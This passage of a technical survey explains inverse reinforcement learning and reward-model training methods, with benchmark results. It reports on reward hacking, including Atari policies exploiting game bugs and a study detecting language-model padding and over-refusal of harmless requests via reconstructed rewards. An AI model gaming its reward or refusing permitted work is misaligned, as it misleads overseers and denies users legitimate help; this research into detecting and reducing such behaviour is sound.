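The constant reward at the end of training becomes a problem when somebody wants to use the reward again, for instance to train a robot with a different body. Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changes the form of the discriminator:

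D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + policy's probability of the action)

The network learns only f, while the policy's probability comes from the policy. When the policy matches the expert, D is still 0.5 everywhere, but exp(f) must equal the expert's probability of the action. This makes f the log-probability reward that Jeon and colleagues found for maximum entropy IRL. The gap of 1.39 in the turning example remains because the policy's own term in D accounts for the change that would otherwise flatten the reward.

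Such a reward transfers badly to new environments, so Fu and colleagues split f into two learned parts:

f = r(state) + γh(next state) − h(state)

The h terms have the form of potential shaping, so they can account for the long-run value of reaching a state. Engineers can discard them after training and keep r. Fu and colleagues prove that r equals the true reward up to a constant if actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect.

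They tested this by training on a four-legged robot and then shrinking and disabling two of its legs. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130.3, against 315.5 for one trained on the true reward. GAIL has no lasting reward to reuse, so they copied its policy directly, which scored −58.8 and failed to move forward.

Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when nothing changes between training and testing. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1,839.8 with a reward that could depend on actions and 891.9 with a state-only reward. GAIL scored 1,642.8.

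### Other limits give other distances

*IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) describes three simpler ways to limit a reward and the distance each produces. The table adds GAIL for comparison. The last column gives the gap between left and right in the turning example, under the best reward each limit allows.

| Limit on the reward | Distance that the policy reduces | Gap between left and right |
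|---|---|---|
| Every score lies between −R and R | 2R × total variation | 2R |
| Scores change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs | K × Wasserstein-1 | K × distance between the two turns |
| Each squared score costs α, averaged over the expert's behaviour | χ² divergence / 4α | 1.9 / α |
| GAIL's penalty | Jensen-Shannon | 1.39 |

The expert and the policy are the same in every row, but the gap can be almost any size. It is 20 with R = 10 and 0.19 with α = 10. The separation in a learned reward therefore depends partly on design choices, not just on the expert.

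Of these distances, only the Wasserstein distance, which the smoothness limit produces, shrinks as the policy approaches the expert without yet overlapping with it. Suppose the expert always steers at 10 degrees and the policy always steers at 11. The two never overlap, so total variation and Jensen-Shannon are both at their maximum, as they would be if the policy steered at 90. The Wasserstein distance is 1 degree when the policy steers at 11 and 80 degrees when it steers at 90.

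Limiting the squared size of the reward can also reduce the amount of data needed. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a squared reward penalty with a KL penalty on the policy, and proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations and K the number of practice episodes. In earlier worst-case guarantees for comparably general settings, the error bound shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data. Halving the error should therefore take about twice as much data instead of four times as much. However, the error is measured on the penalised objective, so the theorem does not guarantee the same rate for ordinary task performance.

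### When the discriminator separates too well

In a continuous environment, the policy never repeats a demonstration exactly, so a large enough discriminator can memorise the demonstrations and output nearly 1 for each of them and nearly 0 for everything the policy does. The discriminator then separates expert from policy perfectly, but GAIL's reward is close to zero for all of the policy's actions. The reward varies so little among these actions that it gives the policy no indication of which to prefer.

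Fu and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier method whose discriminator classified whole trajectories. With only 50 demonstrations, the discriminator overfitted easily and gave the policy a poor learning signal. The method scored −670.7 on Half-Cheetah.

Overconfidence can also make the reward jump suddenly. The reward −log(1 − D) is 4.6 at D = 0.99 and 9.2 at D = 0.9999, so a small change in the discriminator's output can double it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes how a discriminator that becomes overconfident early in training can give very high rewards to poor actions and destabilise the policy. A remedy called CREDO removes these spikes by capping the reward at a fixed maximum, but it can't restore differences between actions that all score close to zero.

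Smoothness can. A *gradient penalty* charges the discriminator for the steepness of its output:

penalty = strength × (slope − target slope)²

The slope is how fast the discriminator's output changes as its input changes. *Spectral normalisation* limits the slope by rescaling each layer's weights so that the layer cannot enlarge the difference between two inputs. A smooth discriminator cannot jump from 1 to 0 between a demonstration and a nearly identical action, so actions closer to the expert's tend to score higher.

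Least-squares losses instead train the discriminator towards fixed target scores, so overshooting a target increases the loss. *ADP* (2026), a method for humanoid locomotion, uses such a loss to compare short windows of the robot's motion with reference motion.

Restraining the discriminator too much can also leave it barely separating good behaviour from bad. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL to play Klask, a table-top game in which two players move magnetic pegs to knock a ball into a goal. To keep training stable, they froze the discriminator whenever it classified more than 75% of the policy's behaviour correctly. They then varied only the distance between peg and ball and recorded the discriminator's output, D. The discriminator correctly ranked closer distances as better throughout, but D ranged only from 0.50 to 0.52. The policy drifted passively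 towards the centre of the board.

The narrow range may not have caused the poor play, because the discriminator may have relied on speed instead of position. The demonstrations contained speeds of up to 0.2 metres per second, but the policy could command up to 1.0. Sohm and colleagues therefore do not attribute the poor play to weak separation.

### A large comparison of the remedies, 2021

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to find out which design choices mattered. They used ten simulated tasks, covering walking robots and a five-fingered hand that opened doors, hammered nails and turned a pen. Each task had 11 demonstrations, with only every twentieth step kept. They drew settings at random for more than 50 design choices, including seven ways to regularise the discriminator, and compared the 95th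 percentile of performance under each option. This measures how well an option does after moderate tuning rather than under one hand-picked configuration.

Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties did slightly worse, about as well as dropout and weight decay, which are standard methods for reducing overfitting and were not designed for adversarial training. Regularisation made little or no difference on the four easiest tasks. It mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and it mattered more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained policy. One explanation is that human behaviour has more quirks for a discriminator to memorise.

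Training the discriminator slowly also regularises it. With no explicit restraint on its network, the best results came from training it 100 to 300 times more slowly than the policy. On the two tasks with human data, the best regulariser was a loss that treats the policy's behaviour as unlabelled instead of bad.

AIRL's form of the reward, log D − log(1 − D), worked best with artificial demonstrations, and GAIL's worked best with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the distance that GAIL's form corresponds to is bounded. AIRL's form corresponds to a KL divergence, which becomes infinite if the policy does anything the expert never does, and a robot hand copying a person may be unable to avoid that. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only two tasks with human data.

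Their results also show that a benchmark can overstate how well a method imitates. GAIL's reward is always positive, so longer episodes accumulate more of it. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ended early if the robot fell over or dropped the pen. GAIL's reward had a large advantage on these tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for episode length, so much of the apparent imitation had come from a bonus for keeping the episode going.

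### Targets that move with the reward

The IQ-Learn method replaces the separate reward and policy with one network that estimates long-run value, from which it computes both. Later variants pull the resulting rewards towards fixed targets, such as +1 for the expert and −1 for the policy. Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, argue that the same targets cannot suit every task, and let them adapt. Their penalty is

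w × [average (expert's reward − expert target)² + average (policy's reward − policy target)²]

During training, each target moves towards the current average reward of its own group. For a fixed policy, the best reward for any state and action is

(ρ_expert − ρ_policy) / (2w(ρ_expert + ρ_policy)) + average of the two targets, weighted by ρ

The first term always lies between −1/(2w) and 1/(2w), so the reward is bounded. RIZE starts with targets of 10 for the expert and 5 for the policy. With w = 0.5, its setting for Humanoid, behaviour that only the expert shows would initially earn a reward of 11, and behaviour that only the policy shows would earn 4. GAIL's optimal reward has no upper limit for behaviour that only the expert shows.

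The formula still gives 4 to every action that only the policy takes, whether it is nearly right or completely wrong. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a squared penalty controls the size of a reward but does not necessarily make it smooth. Any useful differences in reward among those actions must come from how the neural network generalises.

Karimi and Ebadzadeh compared RIZE with three related methods on four simulated robots. With three demonstrations, only RIZE reached expert level on Humanoid, where the other methods' rewards kept growing. The adaptive targets explain only part of this result. RIZE also estimates the whole distribution of future returns instead of just the average, and it failed on Humanoid when the researchers removed that feature. One of the other methods also failed there, even though it kept its value estimates bounded.

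A separate test on Ant gives better evidence for the targets themselves. Versions with an adaptive target for only the expert or only the policy did not reach expert level consistently, and their performance declined over time. RIZE has no proof of convergence, and its results are sensitive to the policy target's starting value and learning rate. Setting w too high restricted the rewards enough to limit learning.

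### Limiting how fast the reward changes

A reward can also destabilise training by changing too quickly, even if its size is reasonable at every moment. Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, penalise the size of each change. Their objective is the probability of the expert's actions under the policy that is optimal for the current reward. They prove that, after an update,

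new objective ≥ expert's advantage over the old policy under the new reward − C × largest change in any score

The advantage here is the difference in return, including a bonus for the policy's entropy. The two sides are equal at the old reward, so choosing the new reward to maximise the right-hand side never lowers the objective. This guarantee holds only if the set of actions is finite and the policy is exactly optimal after every update.

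The theoretical value of C is usually so large that the reward would barely change. The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces it with an adjustable weight, which rises when the reward has changed more than a target amount and falls when it has changed less. The table shows average scores over five runs, with one demonstration per task. ML-IRL is an earlier method with the same objective but no penalty on changes to the reward.

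| | Expert | GAIL | AIRL | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,926 | 997 | 991 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 |
| Humanoid | 5,501 | 508 | 281 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 |
| Walker2d | 5,525 | 4,158 | 73 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 |
| Hopper | 3,633 | 3,536 | 14 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 |
| Half-Cheetah | 12,266 | 1,299 | 2,251 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 |

PIRO beats GAIL by a wide margin on most of these tasks, but ML-IRL does too, so most of that improvement cannot come from the penalty on changes. PIRO's scores are 1% to 18% higher than ML-IRL's. The difference is much larger when a four-legged robot has to navigate a maze. In the largest maze, PIRO scored 8.8, ML-IRL 0.3 and the expert 11.5. When a robot hand had to turn a pen, PIRO scored 254, the best of any method but far below the expert's 1,063. Each iteration took 96 to 178 seconds for PIRO, 93 to 166 for ML-IRL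 and 3 to 14 for GAIL.

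## How does learning a reward by contrast differ from learning it adversarially?

Adversarial methods train the reward and the policy together, so the behaviour that must receive a low reward keeps changing. Contrastive reward learning usually trains the reward first, on a fixed collection of examples. Each example contains one demonstrated or preferred trajectory and one or more negatives, and the reward model learns to pick out the right one. This is ordinary classification, with no second network to keep in balance. The source of the negatives largely determines what the reward measures.

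### Picking one response out of several

Suppose an auditor has two versions of a language model, one from before preference training and one from after, and wants a reward that explains the difference. For each prompt, the auditor mixes one response from the trained model with K responses from the original model. A reward model scores all K + 1 responses, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

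probability that response i came from the trained model = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over the set

The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the right response. Researchers call it the InfoNCE loss.

If the right response scores 2 and two negatives score 1 and −2, their probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives how a loss of this form changes the scores. Each update raises the right response's score in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 1, and lowers each negative's score in proportion to that negative's probability. Here the update lowers the score of 1 about 20 times as much as the score of −2, so negatives that are easy to reject soon have almost no effect on the learned reward.

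With a single negative, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(−gap)), which is the Bradley-Terry loss. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same equivalence from the theory of mutual information. Although the formula is the same, a preference label records which response a person liked, while the auditor's label records only which model wrote each response.

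### Why the normalising constant cancels

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, derive the softmax from the assumption behind maximum entropy IRL. They treat the trained model as a reweighted version of the original:

trained model's probability = original model's probability × exp(score) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is infeasible for text.

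Now suppose that response i came from the trained model and the rest from the original. The probability of drawing this set is the trained model's probability of i multiplied by the original model's probabilities of the others. Substituting the formula above gives

exp(score of i) / Z × product of the original model's probabilities of all K + 1 responses

Only exp(score of i) depends on which response came from the trained model. The other factors are the same for every candidate, so they cancel and leave the softmax. Training therefore needs samples from the two models, but not Z or either model's probabilities.

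The cancellation also means that the data determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt, for example, changes none of the probabilities. A response that scores 7 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. The scale is uncertain too, because the scores estimate the original reward divided by the weight of the KL penalty, and an auditor may not know that weight.

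### The same ratio with a different denominator

Rearranging the formula shows that the best possible score is

log(trained model's probability / original model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

*ViSA* (2026) states this result for any InfoNCE-type contrastive loss. An adversarial discriminator's log-odds also estimate a log density ratio, so both approaches estimate the same kind of quantity. The difference is that the ratio's denominator comes from the policy being trained in adversarial methods, but usually from a fixed source in contrastive ones.

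In the turning example, the expert turns left 80% of the time and the starting policy 20%. After contrastive training with negatives from the starting policy, the scores for left and right differ by 2.77, and this difference stays the same however the policy changes. GAIL's discriminator begins with the same difference in log-odds, but that difference shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the expert.

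A policy that only maximises the contrastive reward will therefore turn left every time, which the expert does not do. With a KL penalty of weight 1 towards the starting policy, the best policy turns left exactly 80% of the time. With a weight of 0.5 it turns left 98% of the time, so the fixed reward reproduces the expert only with the right penalty. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Imitating the Imperfect* that maximising their own learned score can similarly concentrate the policy on a few high-scoring actions instead of reproducing the full range of good behaviour.

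The approaches also differ in how long a reward has to remain accurate. GAIL's reward only needs to guide the policy's next update, after which the discriminator is trained again. A fixed contrastive reward has to give sensible scores to behaviour that neither of its sources produced, because optimisation may lead the policy to such behaviour and the reward won't be corrected. Some methods fall between these cases. AIRL takes its negatives from the policy but is designed to learn a reusable reward, and Pan and colleagues learn a score from recorded demonstrations and then refine it on the policy's own behaviour.

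### Reconstructing the reward behind a trained model

Beigi and colleagues set out to solve the auditor's problem. Their method, contrastive IRL, reconstructs the reward that would explain how preference training changed a language model. To check its reconstructions against known rewards, they used five existing reward models as the ground truth and Llama-2-7B as the original model. By default, the reconstruction used 50,000 training examples and four negatives for each positive.

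The reconstructed rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with the real ones and a Pearson correlation of 0.86 to 0.91. Only one of the five reward models had a rank correlation as high as 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives at least 0.89 for all of them. The reconstructions matched the real rewards on 84% to 88% of pairwise comparisons.

Two rewards can correlate well and still train different policies. Beigi and colleagues therefore trained new policies from the original model on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new policies' responses to those of the real trained models 46% to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean it favoured neither. In a separate comparison, contrastive IRL reached 48.1%, against 38.5% for fine-tuning directly on the trained model's responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) did slightly better at 49.6%, but it trains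 a policy directly on preference pairs and so produces no standalone reward to inspect.

The number of negatives made little difference to rank correlation, which was 0.86 with one negative (the Bradley-Terry case), 0.89 with four and 0.90 with sixteen. Training with sixteen took almost four times as long as with four. Increasing the data from 5,000 to 50,000 examples helped more, raising the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89.

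Because the negatives come from the original model, the reward captures only what preference training changed. If both models pad their answers equally often, padding has a density ratio of 1 and does not affect the reward. An audit of this kind would miss any fault that training left unchanged.

### Finding the features behind hacking

The next step is to find out what the reconstructed reward responds to. Beigi and colleagues do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites the inputs to the reward network's last layer as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Because that layer computes the score as a weighted sum of its inputs, each score can then be split into contributions from individual features.

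A feature counts as suspicious if it raises the score on known examples of reward hacking and its average contribution there is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model with a bias towards long answers, 22 features met both criteria, in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For a model that refused too many harmless requests, 19 features met them, including refusal templates and stock safety phrases.

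The total contribution of the flagged features can then serve as a hacking detector. The table gives its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hacked response gets a higher detector score than a clean one. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Type of hacking | Flagged features | Raw proxy reward | Simple heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimising a synthetic proxy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
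| Long answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

Retraining the model with the flagged contributions subtracted from its reward also reduced the hacking. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while correct refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. In the synthetic case, the true reward rose from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.95 for the best competing method.

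The detector needs roughly 100 to 500 known hacked examples of each type, so somebody must already know what the hacking looks like. Neither baseline in the table learns from such examples, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reconstructed reward adds anything over an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples.

### Ranked and deliberately worsened demonstrations

Rewards for robots and games often have to be learned from mediocre demonstrations, and imitation methods such as GAIL are designed to match the demonstrator's performance. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) uses worse demonstrations as negatives for better ones. Its method, T-REX, adds up the predicted rewards along each trajectory and applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the totals. The learned reward reflects what changes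 as play improves, and that trend may continue past the best demonstration.

For each of eight Atari games, T-REX learned a reward from 12 playthroughs by a partly trained policy, ranked by true score. It beat the best demonstration in seven. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best demonstration and 0.28 for GAIL. These results are the best of three training runs. In a simulated walking task, the method tolerated up to about 15% of pairs being ranked in the wrong order.

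A high final score did not always mean the reward was right. In Q*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly, but the policy repeatedly tricked an enemy into jumping off the board and scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration. In Pong, the reward came to favour long games without a decisive winner. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235.

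Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for people to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator's behaviour. It then adds noise by making the clone choose random actions some fraction of the time, and assumes that more noise means worse performance. Features that become rarer as noise increases probably matter, and the reward can ignore features that are equally common at every noise level because they probably do not.

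They also prove that knowing the complete ranking of policies never leaves more possible rewards than knowing only the best policy. Each randomly chosen comparison halves the set of possible rewards on average, so about seven would remove 99% of it. But trajectories with added noise are not random comparisons, so this figure does not directly apply to them.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.0. D-REX's Q*bert score of 22,544 came from a known bug in the game that gives almost unlimited points.

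Ranking noisier behaviour as worse trains a reward to distinguish skilled behaviour from clumsy behaviour, which is not always the difference that matters. Such a reward could prefer a driver who steers smoothly along the wrong motorway to one who wobbles along the right one. Even so, the direction of the ranking seems to matter most. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites experiments by Cui and colleagues in which the assumption that noise is worse mattered more than the exact relationship between noise and performance. The paper's own method also uses how far apart the noisy policies are, because a ranking alone does not show how much better one trajectory is than another.

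### Failed attempts, weighted by time

Random noise rarely produces the particular mistakes that end a task. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the policy's own failures. It focuses on *trap states*, from which the policy can no longer reach the goal, such as when a robot has pushed an object off the table. Successful demonstrations never visit these states, so a reward function learned only from those demonstrations is not trained to penalise trap states.

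A failed trajectory does not show where it went wrong, and its first steps may have been perfectly good. TW-CRL handles this with a weight w that rises from 0 at the start of a trajectory to 1 at the end:

w(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1) / (exp(αT) − 1))^t

T is the length of the trajectory and α controls how late the weight rises. With T = 10 and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. The reward model learns to predict +w for states in successful trajectories and −w for states in failed ones.

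The loss is the squared error of these predictions, not a softmax, so the targets fix both the scale and the constant that the softmax leaves undetermined. If successes and failures are equally common in the data, the best reward for a state is half the difference between its estimated chances of being a goal state and a trap state. The set of negatives grows during training, which begins with successful demonstrations alone and adds failures as the policy makes them.

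In a maze with hidden traps, TW-CRL scored 253 on average, against 160 for AIRL and 159 for GAIL. In a harder maze it scored 201, against 49 for AIRL and 114 for GAIL. It also found a shortcut that none of the 35 demonstrations had used. Replacing the weights with constants of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final score, as did leaving out either the successes or the failures.

TW-CRL has an advantage over GAIL and AIRL in these tests because it is given labels for which attempts succeeded. For tasks without a clear goal, Li and colleagues classify a trajectory as a success if its true return exceeds a threshold, so the method receives some information about the reward it is supposed to infer. SASR, an earlier method that also learns from failures, is a fairer comparison. It scored 196 in the first maze and 64 in the second.

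### Asking for more separation where the reward fails

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, keep the same negatives throughout but give some of them more weight. Like Beigi and colleagues, they compare a language model's responses before and after preference training, here meant to make the model less toxic. While learning the reward, their method finds pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It then requires a larger margin on those pairs or sharpens the softmax, which has a similar effect. When labels are available, it can also find failures by checking whether the reward correctly classifies each response as toxic or harmless.

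They argue, with a proof, that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards. But the proof doesn't limit the size of the reward, and without a limit, a larger margin need not rule out any ranking. The same is true of maximum margin planning.

The table gives the results for the Pythia-410M model. AUROC measures how well the reward separates preferred from dispreferred responses. The last column is the distance from the true reward after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

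| Method | AUROC | Distance from true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin, all pairs equal | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy, all pairs equal | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found with labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found with labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from small gaps | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from small gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

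Identifying failures by small gaps gave the best separation between preferred and dispreferred behaviour, but the learned rewards matched the true reward least closely. The paper's text says they matched it most closely, which its own figures contradict. Identifying failures with labels improved both the separation and the match to the true reward.

One possible explanation is that some small gaps are correct. If the original model's response was already harmless, the true reward scores the two responses about equally, and requiring a wide gap makes the learned reward include a difference that doesn't exist. Labels add information about which small gaps are mistakes. Without them, the method only strengthens the preferences already in the data.

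The rewards were still useful for training. A small model trained on a failure-aware reward gave toxic responses about 6% of the time, compared with 9% when trained on a standard IRL reward and 4% when trained on the true reward.

### The wrong continuation

Negatives can also come from text that nobody wrote as a bad answer. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) cut passages of mathematical web text in two and treat the first part of each as a prompt. The real continuation is the positive, and the continuations of the other passages in the same training batch are the negatives. With 32 passages in a batch, each prompt has 31 negatives, and the Bradley-Terry loss is averaged over them.

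These negatives teach a reward model to judge whether a continuation fits the text before it, and how much it learns depends on how similar the passages are. When Fan and colleagues cut only between sentences, the passages in a batch usually came from unrelated pages, and the average score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 0.8 points. When they also allowed cuts in the middle of sentences, many passages came from the same page, and the score rose by 7.7 points. They attribute the difference to harder negatives, because a model needs to follow the argument to reject a continuation taken from the next paragraph but needs little understanding to reject one on a different subject.

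They also add a *centring term*, which penalises the square of every score. This pulls scores towards zero, which limits both the constant that the loss leaves undetermined and the gaps between scores. Centring raised the gain on RewardBench 2 from 6.4 to 7.7 points. It mattered more in *best-of-N* selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model chooses one. With centring, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose with N and then levelled off. Without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below the accuracy of random choice.

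A constant for each prompt cannot explain this, because it raises the scores of all N answers equally. Fan and colleagues suspect that centring instead removes occasional answers with very high, unwarranted scores. Such outliers are more likely to appear when there are more answers to choose from.

Using the reward to train a policy gave weaker evidence for the method. Training with the reward raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 26.8% to 42.0%. Two reward models trained on 26 million curated preference pairs gave similar scores, 41.9% and 43.9%. But using the same reward network before it had trained on any web text already raised the score to 39.9%, so the contrastive training accounts for only about 2 of the 15 points gained.

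## What do margin terms do to a reward model trained on human preferences?

A margin term makes the Bradley-Terry loss ask for a wider gap between the preferred and dispreferred response. It subtracts an amount m, the margin, from the gap before computing the loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(gap − m)))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists margin terms as a common extension of the standard loss, but Lambert writes that training on how strong people's preferences are, which is the usual source of margins, has not become standard practice. Experimental results also conflict, and most of the experiments measure benchmark accuracy without training a policy.

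### How hard the loss pushes

Each training step pushes the two scores apart in proportion to the slope of the loss. Without a margin, the size of this slope is 1/(1 + exp(gap)), the probability that the model gives to the wrong answer. With a margin m, it is 1/(1 + exp(gap − m)).

| Gap | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight without a margin | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Weight with a margin of 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

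A constant margin reduces the weight of hard pairs relative to easy ones, although margins are often said to make training concentrate on hard pairs. A margin of 1 more than doubles the weight of a pair that the model already orders correctly by 2, but adds only 8% to the weight of a pair that it gets wrong by 2. The wrong pair then counts 3.5 times as much as the right one, down from 7.4 times without a margin. Concentrating training on hard pairs requires a larger margin for them than for easy ones.

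The weight never reaches zero, with or without a margin. If people disagree about a pair, their labels push the gap in opposite directions and balance at some finite value. But if the reward model can order every training pair correctly, no labels push the other way, so the gaps keep growing until training stops. A margin delays when the push becomes weak but doesn't give the gaps a stopping point.

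### What a margin costs in calibration

Suppose that 75% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the training data include all their votes. Under the plain loss, the two groups' pushes balance at a gap of 1.10, which the Bradley-Terry formula translates back into 75%. With a margin, they balance when

0.75 / (1 + exp(gap − m)) = 0.25 / (1 + exp(−gap − m))

For a margin of 1, the solution is a gap of 1.78, which would imply that 86% of people prefer A. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

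| Annotators who prefer A | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best gap without a margin | 0 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Best gap with a margin of 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.10 |
| Agreement that this gap implies | 50% | 68% | 86% | 96% |
| Best gap with a margin of 3 | 0 | 2.32 | 3.70 | 5.08 |
| Agreement that this gap implies | 50% | 91% | 98% | 99% |

The order of the responses survives, but a margin of 3 makes a 60–40 split look like near-consensus.

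Anyone who knows the margin could undo the distortion for a single pair, but this no longer works with three responses. If 75% of people prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 90% prefer A to C, because the two score gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20. With a margin of 1, the gaps that minimise the loss on each pair separately are 1.78, 1.78 and 3.10. Since 1.78 + 1.78 is 3.56, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the trained scores will miss the best gap on at least one of them.

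Whether this matters depends on how engineers use the scores. Best-of-N selection only needs the scores to rank responses correctly, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

Many datasets could not train a reward model to give calibrated scores anyway, because their makers remove disagreement between annotators. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people judge most pairs. They averaged the three most similar judgements, dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these varied widely, and dropped a further 22% whose average rounded to no preference. Each of the 7,118 remaining pairs has one label, so the loss does not reflect how annotators' votes were split.

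### Margins that follow the strength of preference

The plain loss treats a pair the same whether one response is slightly or much better than the other. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) and several other papers try to fix this. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) asked annotators how strongly they preferred a response and set a larger margin for stronger preferences. In an example from Lambert, if people rate the two responses 5 and 2, the margin is 3.

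On Meta's own test of helpfulness, the margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference in quality. It also pushed scores towards the extremes, forming two clusters. A larger margin strengthened both effects. The calibration example shows one way the clustering can happen, since a margin produces a wide gap in scores even when the majority is modest.

Meta later dropped the margin term because its improvements diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This may be because a large enough set of comparisons already shows which differences are big, so the strength labels add little.

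*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that adding margins based on estimated preference strength improved a reward model when applied to a whole dataset. The gains were minor when the margins were applied only to the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, because those pairs were already far apart.

Wang and colleagues compared the margin with another way to use the same information. Their annotators marked the better response as slightly better, better or much better, which gives m a value of 1, 2 or 3. Instead of subtracting m from the gap, the *scaled loss* multiplies the whole loss by it:

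loss = m × log(1 + exp(−gap))

The scaled loss is equivalent to showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. If the model already orders a "much better" pair correctly by 4, the margin loss gives the pair a weight of 0.27 and the scaled loss gives it 0.05. If the model gets the pair wrong by 2, the weights are 0.99 and 2.64. The scaled loss therefore puts its extra weight on serious mistakes, whereas the margin loss also keeps widening gaps that are already large. The scaled loss also leaves the best gap for a 75–25 split at 1.10, as long as both sides feel equally strongly.

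Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 ranked pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The models trained with the plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Although the margin did not change the overall score, it raised accuracy on safety from 90.5% to 94.6% and lowered it on reasoning from 97.9% to 94.8%.

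Wang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO versions of all three losses. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares chatbots' answers after correcting for length, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with a standard error of about 1.7. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, they scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a confidence interval of almost 3 points either way. Wang and colleagues take these results as support for the scaled loss, but the differences are much smaller than the uncertainty. Their reinforcement learning runs produced far better policies, one of which scored 85.0 on Arena Hard. Those runs used only a reward model trained with the scaled loss, so they don't show whether another loss would have done worse.

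Strength labels can also be unreliable. Agreement between Wang and colleagues' annotators was only moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect, before filtering the data raised it to 0.88. Xie, Bai and colleagues (*When Distance Distracts*, 2025) tested the margin and scaled losses on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of many public datasets. The margin lowered accuracy by about one point with both base models, and they suggest that overfitting to noisy margins may be the cause.

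*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger instead of numerical ratings. The score gap on the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one, so if A beats B by more than C beats D, the gap between A and B has to exceed the gap between C and D. This margin grows and shrinks with the reward model's own scores, so nobody has to choose its scale. The margin still doesn't limit the scores, since doubling them all widens the difference between the two gaps.

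### Larger margins for pairs that look alike

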